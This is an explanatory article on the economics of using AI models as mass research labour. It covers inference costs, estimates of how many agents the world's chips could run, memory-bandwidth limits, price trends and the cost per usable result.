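# AI as mass research labour: the economics of cheap, copyable thinking in science, drug discovery and weapons development

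## What it means to use AI as research labour

Using AI as research labour means having trained AI models do work in place of human researchers, such as reading the literature, proposing explanations, writing code, designing experiments and attempting proofs. The idea attracts interest because a model is enormously expensive to develop, but each extra copy costs only the computing time to run it. If the model is any good at research, an organisation can buy in bulk work that has always depended on a small supply of people who take decades to train. Enthusiasts expect this to compress decades of science into years, while sceptics reply that thinking was seldom what slowed research down.

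A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Inference means running the trained model. Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and suppliers usually charge by the token. A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model, and many copies can run at once on separate tasks. An agent is a copy that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code, a search engine or laboratory equipment.

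### Train once, run many times

A drug company that wants a second medicinal chemist will in practice hire one away from another employer, which adds nothing to the world's supply. Training a new one takes twenty-odd years of school and university and then several more learning the trade, and the first chemist's knowledge hardly shortens any of that. The owner of an AI model can copy it without this delay, and the thousandth copy starts with the same knowledge as the first and costs no more to run.

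Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, put rough numbers on the contrast for the research group Epoch AI. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. (An instance in that sense is one installation of the model. An installation can serve many sessions side by side, so a training cluster can run more copies than the division suggests.)

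The gap between training and inference looks narrower when measured in money. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, which relies on press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference. Each copy costs little to run, but the total is large because there are so many. "Train once" is also a simplification. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. A developer that wants to stay ahead also has to pay again for the next model.

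Erdil and Besiroglu also work out how the arrangement affects growth. Let T be the computation used for training and I the computation used for inference. They assume that doubling I doubles output, since twice as many copies do twice as much. They also assume that a developer can cut training by a factor of x and make up for it by multiplying inference by x^c. Earlier Epoch AI work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Making that trade until training is down to a single unit shows that output is proportional to I × T^c. Doubling the stock of chips doubles both T and I, so output rises by a factor of 2 × 2^c. When c is 1, output quadruples, because there are twice as many copies and each does twice as much with its computing time.

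Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the tradeoff between training and inference holds only over a few orders of magnitude. For research, the assumption that twice as many copies will do twice as much useful work is probably shakier. It holds for answering customer emails, but two copies looking for the same proof may well both find it, duplicating the work.

### The country of geniuses

The best-known version of the idea comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of copies of what he calls powerful AI. This is a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a remote worker can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory robots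 or people. He estimates, based on projected cluster sizes for about 2027, that the chips used to train it could run millions of copies. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and could work on its own task or in a team.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei repeated the definition and imagined 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027, each taking ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes. The same passage describes AI systems running "hundreds of times faster than humans", which seems inconsistent with the factor of ten. This time he meant to raise alarm, and Fortune (2026) reported the essay mainly as a warning to policymakers about national security. The head count is perhaps the least fanciful part of the scenario. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that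 two years' output of chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models.

Amodei runs a company that sells the AI copies he describes, so he has an interest in people believing his account. He says in the first essay that he worries about sounding like a propagandist, and he calls his predictions guesses. They are useful here because he explains his reasoning, including the parts that weaken his case.

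### More copies, faster copies, better copies

His definition contains three different increases, and forecasts often multiply them together without asking whether the work in question responds to each.

Running more copies of an AI helps when a job splits into independent pieces. A thousand copies can assess a thousand candidate molecules in the time one copy needs to assess one. Extra copies help much less with an argument in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

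Faster copies do shorten that kind of argument, provided the steps consist of thinking. Amodei explains the 10-to-100 range in a footnote, saying that in 2024 a model could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A person might take two minutes to read a page and ten to type it, which gives ratios of about 60 and 30, both within the range. But typing speed is a rough measure of research speed, and models now often write many pages of working before answering, which reduces their speed advantage.

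The lead also depends on what the copy is working with. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) counts 6.8 million agents as equal to 68 million to 680 million people at code and documents, but found no such multiplier in ordinary desktop software, with its menus and loading times. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, the best agent then succeeded about as often as people did (72.7% against 72.4%), and agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. OpenAI has since reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes a task in simulation, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at roughly 75. These are separate gains in quality and speed, and forecasters need to know which one they are using.

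Better copies are the hardest to quantify. A stronger researcher picks the experiment worth running or sees the connection between two known facts, and it is not obvious that any number of weaker researchers could do the same. Amodei noted that by January 2026 some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to AI, and that models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Models have since gone much further in mathematics. Yet in November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*). A million copies of such a model are not equivalent to a million employees, though they may be worth more on the parts of the job they do well.

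The three increases also compete for the same chips. In a study of the economics of inference, Epoch AI found that the top speed suppliers can reach by charging more per token varies roughly inversely with the square root of a model's parameter count, at least for models that use all their parameters on every token. A model four times larger therefore runs at about half the speed. A forecast that combines the biggest head count, the top speed and the strongest model probably counts some of the same chips twice.

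### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's boldest prediction is about biology, the field he trained in. He expects powerful AI to bring about in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks the rate could rise tenfold or more with "a lot more talented, creative researchers", and he gives several reasons. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s,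 but took another 25 years to realise they could turn it into a general editing tool. The successful projects were often scrappy and lightly funded. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

All but the last of these points are about the quality of researchers rather than their number. If the same few people keep making the discoveries, ten times as many average biologists would not produce ten times as many discoveries like CRISPR, so the prediction depends heavily on the copies being as good as the best scientists. Hindsight also weakens the evidence, because a missed opportunity is easy to spot once somebody has taken it, and the 1980s literature presumably held thousands of other curiosities that led nowhere. Another possible explanation for repeated success is that a scientist with one famous result finds it easier to get money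 and good students for the next. The scrappy projects are some evidence against that explanation, but they are anecdotes.

Amodei puts the speedup at tenfold rather than a hundredfold because of serial time, the time that steps take when each has to wait for the one before. Experiments take a certain amount of time, and researchers must repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what nobody could have deduced. A project that needs eight rounds of animal experiments in sequence, at three months a round, takes two years whether ten copies of an AI interpret the results or ten million. Ten million copies can, however, run a great many such projects side by side, so he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

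He lists five things that limit research once intelligence is plentiful. The outside world has its own speed, as with the animals. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. People impose constraints through laws, habits and clinical trial rules. Finally, physical laws cannot be broken.

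Amodei reasons about these limits using an idea from economics, the marginal return, which is how much one more unit of labour or land adds when nothing else changes. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. He proposes considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and on what timescale. The timescale matters because some limits ease over time. Clever researchers may find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or design trials that need fewer patients. He expects the limits to hold intelligence back severely at first and less so later.

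That puts him between two views. One is that data and social friction set the pace, so better-than-human intelligence adds little. He says the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias have raised this view seriously, though he doesn't think they fully hold it. The other is that the speed-up need not stop near tenfold. In the scenario, each problem gets more intellectual effort than all of humanity has ever spent on it, and nobody has much experience of how far that much effort can shrink an "irreducible" delay. Neither side can point to a case that settles the disagreement, which depends on how many rounds of experiment a discovery needs. That number surely differs from field to field.

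### What research money buys

Research and development (R&D) budgets cover equipment, materials, computing time and, in medicine, trials on people, as well as salaries. A mathematician needs little beyond a salary, but an AI company can spend far more on computing than on staff. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, of which $6.8 billion went on computing. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff and everything else, so staff accounted for at most 30% of the company's costs.

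The main attraction of AI research labour is less the saving on salaries than the fact that research results can be shared without being used up. Every laboratory that learns a method for editing genes can use it without leaving less for the others, whereas a plumber's repair serves only one house. Economists call such shareable goods non-rival, and Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth around them in 1990. With unchanged technology, doubling the workers and machines in an economy doubles its output. If the number of researchers doubles too, better technology arrives sooner for everybody, so output more than doubles. Epoch AI's researchers argue that this effect is stronger in an AI economy, because it can copy its workers as well as its ideas.

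Because an idea can be reused without limit, finding it a second time adds almost nothing except some confidence that it is right. Mass research labour can therefore waste effort on duplication, as human researchers already do. Copies of one model share the same training, so they will very likely try the same ideas and miss the same alternatives. This could make the duplication worse unless someone takes care to give them different lines of work.

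The case for AI as mass research labour therefore depends on four conditions holding together. There must be enough chips to run the copies after other uses have taken their share; Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and inference. A finished piece of research must cost less from copies than from people, including the cost of failed attempts and checking. The work must be divisible enough that even the ten-thousandth copy can do something the others are not already doing. Other things the research needs, such as instruments, animals, patients or permits, must not run short first. A surplus of one input does not make up for a shortage of another, so adding copies would not shorten a two-year trial.

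## How many AI researchers the world's chips could run

Forecasters estimate the number of potential AI workers by dividing the available computing capacity by the capacity one copy needs. Both numbers are hard to determine. Estimates since 2025 range from about a hundred thousand workers to eight billion, partly because some cover one company and others the whole world, and partly because forecasters disagree about how much capacity a copy needs.

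The simplest estimate counts only arithmetic. A model does roughly two operations per token for each parameter in use, so a model that uses 500 billion parameters at a time needs about a trillion operations per token. If its developer trained it with 10^26 operations over 100 days, the training chips averaged about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. If they kept up that pace when running the finished model, they would produce about 12 million tokens a second, enough for 1.2 million copies at ten tokens a second each, which is close to the speed of human thought. Amodei's "millions" of copies come from similar reasoning about the cluster that trains the model.

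In practice, chips running a model work below their top arithmetic speed, partly because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In an October 2025 estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumed that they reach only 5% to 30% of that speed.

### Why memory sets the limit

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters from memory and do a little arithmetic with each. According to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second but can read only about 3.6 terabytes in that time. It could therefore do nearly 280 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but writing a token for a single user requires only about one operation per byte.

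Operators get round this by batching, in which the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to produce the next token for many copies together. The number of copies is limited because each one needs its own record of what it has read and written so far, called the KV cache. The cache saves the chip from reprocessing the whole session at every step, but it grows as the session goes on, and the chip also has to read it for every token.

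Let W be the size of the parameters, K the size of one copy's cache, B the number of copies sharing a chip and M the amount of data the chip can read from memory per second. Each step generates one token for every copy and takes (W + B × K) / M seconds. Adding copies therefore slows all of them down, and B can rise only until W + B × K fills the chip's memory.

Dean imagines a 2027 chip that holds 17.8 terabytes and reads 720 terabytes a second. A model of 10 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would take up 5 terabytes. Setting aside another 1.8 terabytes for other purposes leaves 11 for caches. If sessions average 20,000 tokens, each copy needs about 25 gigabytes of cache, so the chip has room for 440 copies. Each step reads the model and the caches, 16 terabytes in all, so each copy would write 45 tokens a second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies.

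The same thousand chips could instead run fewer copies at a higher speed. If the operator spreads each installation of the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on it, the chips can run 1,000 copies in total, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is then 30 times as fast, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Running all 440,000 copies at the higher speed would take 440 times as many chips.

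Session length matters just as much. In Dean's example, stretching the average session from 20,000 tokens to a million would cut the number of copies per chip from 440 to about nine, unless the model's designers found a way to compress the cache. Agents do run long sessions, because they keep rereading files, search results and their own earlier work. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, report that long agent sessions now dominate commercial traffic. In the data they released, which includes sessions of over a million tokens, more than 95% of what agents read was already in the cache. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models, accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens against 1.4 trillion for people, and that most of the agents' tokens came from rereading. An agent's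 cache still has to be stored while the agent waits for a simulation to finish.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how fast Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, could write if it ran on all 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40% of the total supply, measured by arithmetic speed. The estimate ranges from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text each request carries. The number of AI researchers could therefore vary by a factor of 40 with the same chips and model.

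Arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to growth. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li used it in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that, over that year, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. An estimate extrapolated from arithmetic would have been too low by a factor of 1.8.

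Newer chips account for much of the difference. A benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve while giving each a minimum speed, such as 20 or 60 tokens a second. It uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap open model from China. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia's GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip and its older H200 served 1.4. Nvidia advertises a smaller gain, up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt, because each new chip also draws more power.

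### Epoch AI's count for 2025 to 2027

The most careful count so far is the October 2026 study that Li and Bye summarise. It starts from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside the processor in an AI chip, which Li and Bye treat as the component that limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Li calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips the HBM shipments projected for 2025 through 2027 could supply. He then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run at once, counting each continuously running session as one agent.

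Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the world's chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models, the most capable available. The estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 30 to 60 million, while the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same hardware is 1.9 billion. At the benchmark rate of 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. The same number of chips would run only one or two Fable 5 agents each.

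An agent can run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent works as many hours as 4.2 employees. Stewart's figure of 140 to 720 million full-time employees therefore corresponds to about 33 to 171 million agents before rounding. Even the low end exceeds the number of knowledge workers in the United States, which is about 100 million. If the chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the total would be equivalent to 8 billion full-time employees, roughly one for every person alive.

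This conversion is more modest than some others because it doesn't account for agents working faster than people. Multiplying by Amodei's factor of 10 as well would raise the range from 140 to 720 million to 1.4 to 7.2 billion. But the factor of 4.2 is generous, since it assumes that every agent has useful work to do at all hours of the week.

### Earlier counts

Dean's April 2025 forecast estimated how many AI researchers the leading developer would run for its own research at the end of 2027. His summary gives about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6% of the company's computing. His detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is about 32 times human speed if people think at ten words a second, as he assumes. Multiplying copies by speed gives 50 million human-equivalents from the summary and about 19 million from the table. Both figures depend on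 a specialised chip that did not exist when he wrote, and on the scenario's assumption that developers will by then have fit a vastly superhuman researcher into a model a fifth the size of the one they began the year with.

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for OpenAI started with the number of tokens processed per day. Using press reports, Epoch AI put the company's hardware for running models at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, about 44% of its total. That was enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day from GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model. Epoch AI also estimated about 20 trillion tokens a day from usage figures, based on 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages at about 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter of that amount from business customers who connect their own software. It combined the two methods to get an estimate of 19 trillion.

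The next step was to divide by the number of tokens in a human working day, which they estimated in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which makes 240,000 tokens in eight hours and gives OpenAI 80 million digital workers. The second used the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, set by the evaluation group METR. This was typically between 100,000 and a million, so a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens and OpenAI has 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the methods gave a middle estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

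An older approach compares the hardware with a brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a guess that could be badly wrong, the same OpenAI chips would match only about 100,000 people. That is still about ten times the number of people then employed at the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000. But the comparison is a poor guide to existing AI workers, because nobody has built a model that uses its arithmetic as a brain does.

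### How many tokens an expert's hour takes

The METR figures also provide a check on the newer count. An agent that uses 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour of human work must write 28 to 278 tokens a second to keep pace with a person. At 20 tokens a second, the slowest tier in the Artificial Analysis benchmark, the same work would take it about 1.4 to 14 hours. So if the operator runs as many agents as possible on each chip, each agent may do much less work per hour than a person, even on tasks it can do.

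Together, this tenfold range and the fortyfold range from session length make the total uncertain by a factor of about 400. If Kimi K2.6 needs about as many tokens as GPT-5 did, the GB200s and GB300s in the world at the end of 2025 could do the work of between 5 million and 2 billion people.

GPT-5 is now well over a year old, and newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear end point. An hour of a chemist's thinking about why a reaction failed probably takes more tokens to replace, because the agent has to follow up explanations that turn out to be wrong, perhaps only much later. Research could easily take ten times more or fewer tokens per hour than debugging, which would make the head count ten times lower or higher.

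### How many of the chips are free

All of these chips already have other uses. Dean's table for late 2027 has the leading company spending 20% of its computing on training runs, 22% on generating training data, 35% on experiments, 13% on customers and 4% on monitoring its models, which leaves 6% for running AI researchers. Dean calls the table a best guess, but he sensibly argues that running more researchers would take computing away from the experiments they need to do. AI research is unusual in that its experiments and its workforce run on the same chips, though fields that depend on heavy simulation have a milder form of the problem.

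Applying 6% to the whole of Li and Bye's total would leave 2 to 10 million frontier agents for research, working as many hours as 8 to 43 million people. Even that may be too high, because Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. Google and Meta, for example, have used much of theirs to recommend videos and posts. Developers of the best models can't simply take those chips, though they can bid for them.

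Weak demand could free up more. Li and Bye calculate that if just 20% of the hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if their revenue kept growing fivefold annually. The industry may therefore end up with more agents than customers want. Researchers could then get the surplus cheaply, unless the chips' owners see the glut coming and stop building. (Prices, and the possibility of a shortage instead, come up in the next section.)

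Some of the hardware will also arrive late. Li and Bye warn that data centre construction could hold up chips that manufacturers have already made. Such delays matter more because the industry is growing so fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If memory shipments grew at the same rate, 2027 alone would supply nearly two-thirds of the three-year total, and a delay of a few months would push much of that supply into 2028.

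Not all the memory ends up in chips like these, either. Epoch AI compared the total supply of HBM with the amount four large chip designers used, and found a gap that reached 38% of the supply in the last quarter of 2024. The gap includes memory that Chinese companies stockpiled and memory that other designers ordered, as well as error in the estimates.

The memory bandwidth of AI chips already shipped gives a rough cross-check. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for March put the world total at 70 million terabytes a second, growing 4.1-fold a year. Each copy in Dean's slower arrangement uses about 1.6 terabytes a second, so the world's AI chips could run some 43 million copies if they did nothing else. Dean's model is hypothetical and real chips could not be divided among copies so neatly, but tens of millions of large-model agents looks like the right order of magnitude for existing hardware.

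### Whether a running agent equals a worker

These totals count hours or tokens, and we can convert them into numbers of researchers only if an agent can do a researcher's job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. One of those two, Fable 5.2, had set a record on the index the week before (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

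Epoch AI is a research organisation, so the test bears directly on the question of AI researchers. But it covers one small employer whose staff mostly work with data and text. Epoch AI also built a benchmark, InnovationEval, to find out whether frontier models can automate AI research and development. Stewart reports that in October the short answer was "not yet".

Such answers can go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, data analysis and animation, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. At its release in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing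 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Multiplying the head count by a pass rate like this one would give the true number of workers only if someone already knew which projects had failed. At 41%, a manager who hands out 100 projects gets back about 59 that fall short of a professional's work, and somebody has to find out which ones they are.

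## What a unit of AI research work costs

Paying someone to find the failed projects adds to the cost of AI work. The cost of running the model is also hard to state, because the price of reaching a given standard falls every few months while the price of using the best available model tends to rise. People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are often both right, because they mean different prices.

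According to Epoch AI, Apple reportedly lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. That would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. A million output tokens therefore cost about $60 with Opus 4.7 and $12 with Kimi K2.6, including the cost of everything the model reads along the way. If an hour's programming takes 100,000 to a million tokens, as METR's tasks did for GPT-5, it costs roughly $6 to $60 with Opus 4.7 and $1.20 to $12 with Kimi K2.6. By comparison, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which uses METR's data.

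### The price of a fixed standard

The fixed-performance price is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a set score on a test. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked it for Epoch AI on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. A model usually scores higher with a larger budget for thinking, so each model has a curve of score against cost. Epoch AI overlaid these curves to find the cheapest way to reach each score at each date (Huxiu, *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜*, 2026). Comparing prices per token can mislead, since a model with tokens ten times cheaper costs three times as much to use if it needs thirty times as many.

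Roodman found that the price fell by about 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. The fall was faster in mathematics (16 to 19 times a year) and slower in games (7 to 10 times). These measurements start in 2023. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) also give the thirteenfold rate for "the past five years", but they describe their evidence from before 2023 as coarser. That evidence goes back to OpenAI's full release of GPT-3 in November 2021.

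Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 a question. They calculate that the cost fell 725-fold. That is roughly 80-fold a year, far faster than the average.

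The price in the example falls steeply because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices initially fall 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and that two years later they fall 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors then erode. The slower rate is probably better for budgeting a research task that models could already do in 2024.

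Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the cheapest price on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted the equation

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

where t is time and logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The coefficient c gives the change in price over time for an unchanged score. Among the models that offered the best value at their date, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems from GitHub, it fell 4.7-fold. But that last figure comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a rise in price to a 32-fold fall. SWE-bench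 is the closest of the three to the work that research agents do, so the evidence is weakest where it matters most here.

Gundlach and colleagues also separated the causes of the fall. Anyone with the hardware can offer an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Open-model prices on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.43 and better algorithms for the remaining 3.2 or so, where "better algorithms" also covers better training data and small models trained to imitate large ones. Including closed models adds a factor of 1.15, which the study attributes to competition, and the three factors multiply to 5.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the algorithmic factor is close to the rate at which algorithms cut the cost of training.

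Nils Lehr, a reader, commented under Roodman and Bye's summary that AI companies make heavy losses, so some of the fall in prices may come from investors subsidising customers. This breakdown helps with that objection, because firms that only host someone else's open model have less reason to sell at a loss, and their prices fell nearly as fast on GPQA Diamond. On the mathematics problems, the gap between all models and open ones was a factor of 2.5, so subsidy or competition may have mattered more there.

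Other estimates differ more widely. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* calculates that in August 2026 a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses an index built from 21,024 posted prices and finds that the quality-adjusted price only about halved each year over 2025 and 2026. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose answers may have leaked into the training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the yearly price change by 0.49 log points, about two-thirds the size of the headline fall of 0.73.

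Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between the best deal on the market and the typical one. Roodman tracks the best deal, which a laboratory gets only if it keeps switching to whichever model is cheapest and retests its work each time.

### The price of the best model

The frontier price is the cost of running the strongest model available at a given time. Gundlach and colleagues found that it rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the same three tests. The range is rough because only five to seven models set records on each test in their data. Prices per token mostly fell over the period, but the best models were larger and generated much longer reasoning. In the study's example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a 1% improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

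Some of the apparent progress in AI therefore comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved at about half the overall pace. On the other two tests, the difference was only 12% to 14%. This may be because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, raised those scores without directly adding to the cost of using the model.

Agents cost more to run because they work for so long. Quartz (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agentic coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat. Difficult puzzles can also be expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test.

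Research uses both cheap models and expensive frontier models. A group that wants to sort 100,000 abstracts can wait until a good enough model becomes cheap. A group working on a famous unsolved problem usually has to pay for a frontier model, because people have presumably already tried the cheap ones. The most valuable research labour may therefore stay expensive even as the rest becomes almost free.

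### Whether longer thinking stays expensive

Ord argues that the frontier price could limit what agents do in practice. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown exponentially. To see whether the cost per hour of human work replaced had grown too, Ord took a METR chart of time horizon against spending and divided spending by time horizon.

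Each model had a task length at which its hourly cost was lowest. That minimum ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, and costs rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour, as much as the human engineer, on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the length at which it fails half the time. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that each new ability may at first cost too much to use, and that practical use will fall further and further behind record performance.

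Ord warns that the OpenAI figures may be several times too high, because METR estimated them from the prices of an older model. His method probably also overstates costs. The chart shows the spending limit per task, and a few long, expensive tasks can raise the limit a model needs to reach its full horizon, even if a typical task costs much less. His numbers are therefore better read as upper bounds than as typical costs.

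In a related post, Ord argued that the problem comes from how developers now improve models. Reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer chains of thought. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but someone has to pay for the longer thinking at every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the burden lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. If a new ability costs $50,000 a task at first and the price falls tenfold a year, it costs $500 two years later.

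The same reply gives reasons why the fall could slow. Below a certain size, a model may be unable to do general agentic work, however well its developers train it. Small models trained to imitate large ones also seem more brittle in use than their test scores suggest, so part of the measured fall may not carry over to real projects.

Ord and Epoch AI disagree less than their exchange suggests, because Ord looked only at models that were the best of their time, while Epoch AI looked at how prices change afterwards. The remaining question is how long a buyer has to wait. If a task costs ten times the human price when a model first manages it, and the price then falls five- to tenfold a year, AI matches the human price after 12 to 17 months. That delay hardly matters to a project that will take a decade, but matters a great deal to a laboratory racing to publish first.

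### The cost of a result somebody can use

All these prices are for attempts, and a researcher needs results. A better measure is

cost per usable result = (running cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ success rate

If 40% of attempts succeed, a buyer needs 2.5 attempts on average for each success and has to run and check them all. The formula holds only if the checker never makes a mistake. A wrong result that passes the check adds costs later, sometimes large ones.

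Suppose an agent proposes an explanation for a failed chemical reaction. Each attempt costs $3 to run, an expert who earns $120 an hour takes two hours to check it, and 40% of the explanations are right. Each usable explanation then costs ($3 + $240) ÷ 0.4, or about $608, including $7.50 to run the model. Now suppose the agent tries to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Each attempt again costs $3 to run, but only 2% succeed, and each check costs one cent in computing time. The following table uses these invented figures to show the effect of a thirteenfold fall in the running cost.

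| How each attempt is checked | Running cost | Checking cost | Success rate | Cost per usable result | After a thirteenfold fall in running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By an expert, in two hours | $3 | $240 | 40% | $608 | $601 |
| By a proof checker | $3 | $0.01 | 2% | $151 | $12 |

A year of falling prices cuts the chemist's costs by about 1% and the mathematician's by 92%. The chemist would gain far more from a better model, since raising the success rate from 40% to 80% would halve the cost. The mathematician can use an agent that fails 49 times out of 50 because rejecting a failure costs almost nothing. If an expert had to check the proofs by hand at the same $240 each, each success would cost $12,150.

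Machine checking also costs money, because someone has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If that takes an expert two hours, it adds $240 once per theorem, however many attempts follow, and brings the mathematician's total to about $391. Software tests work similarly, although they can miss errors that a proof would rule out.

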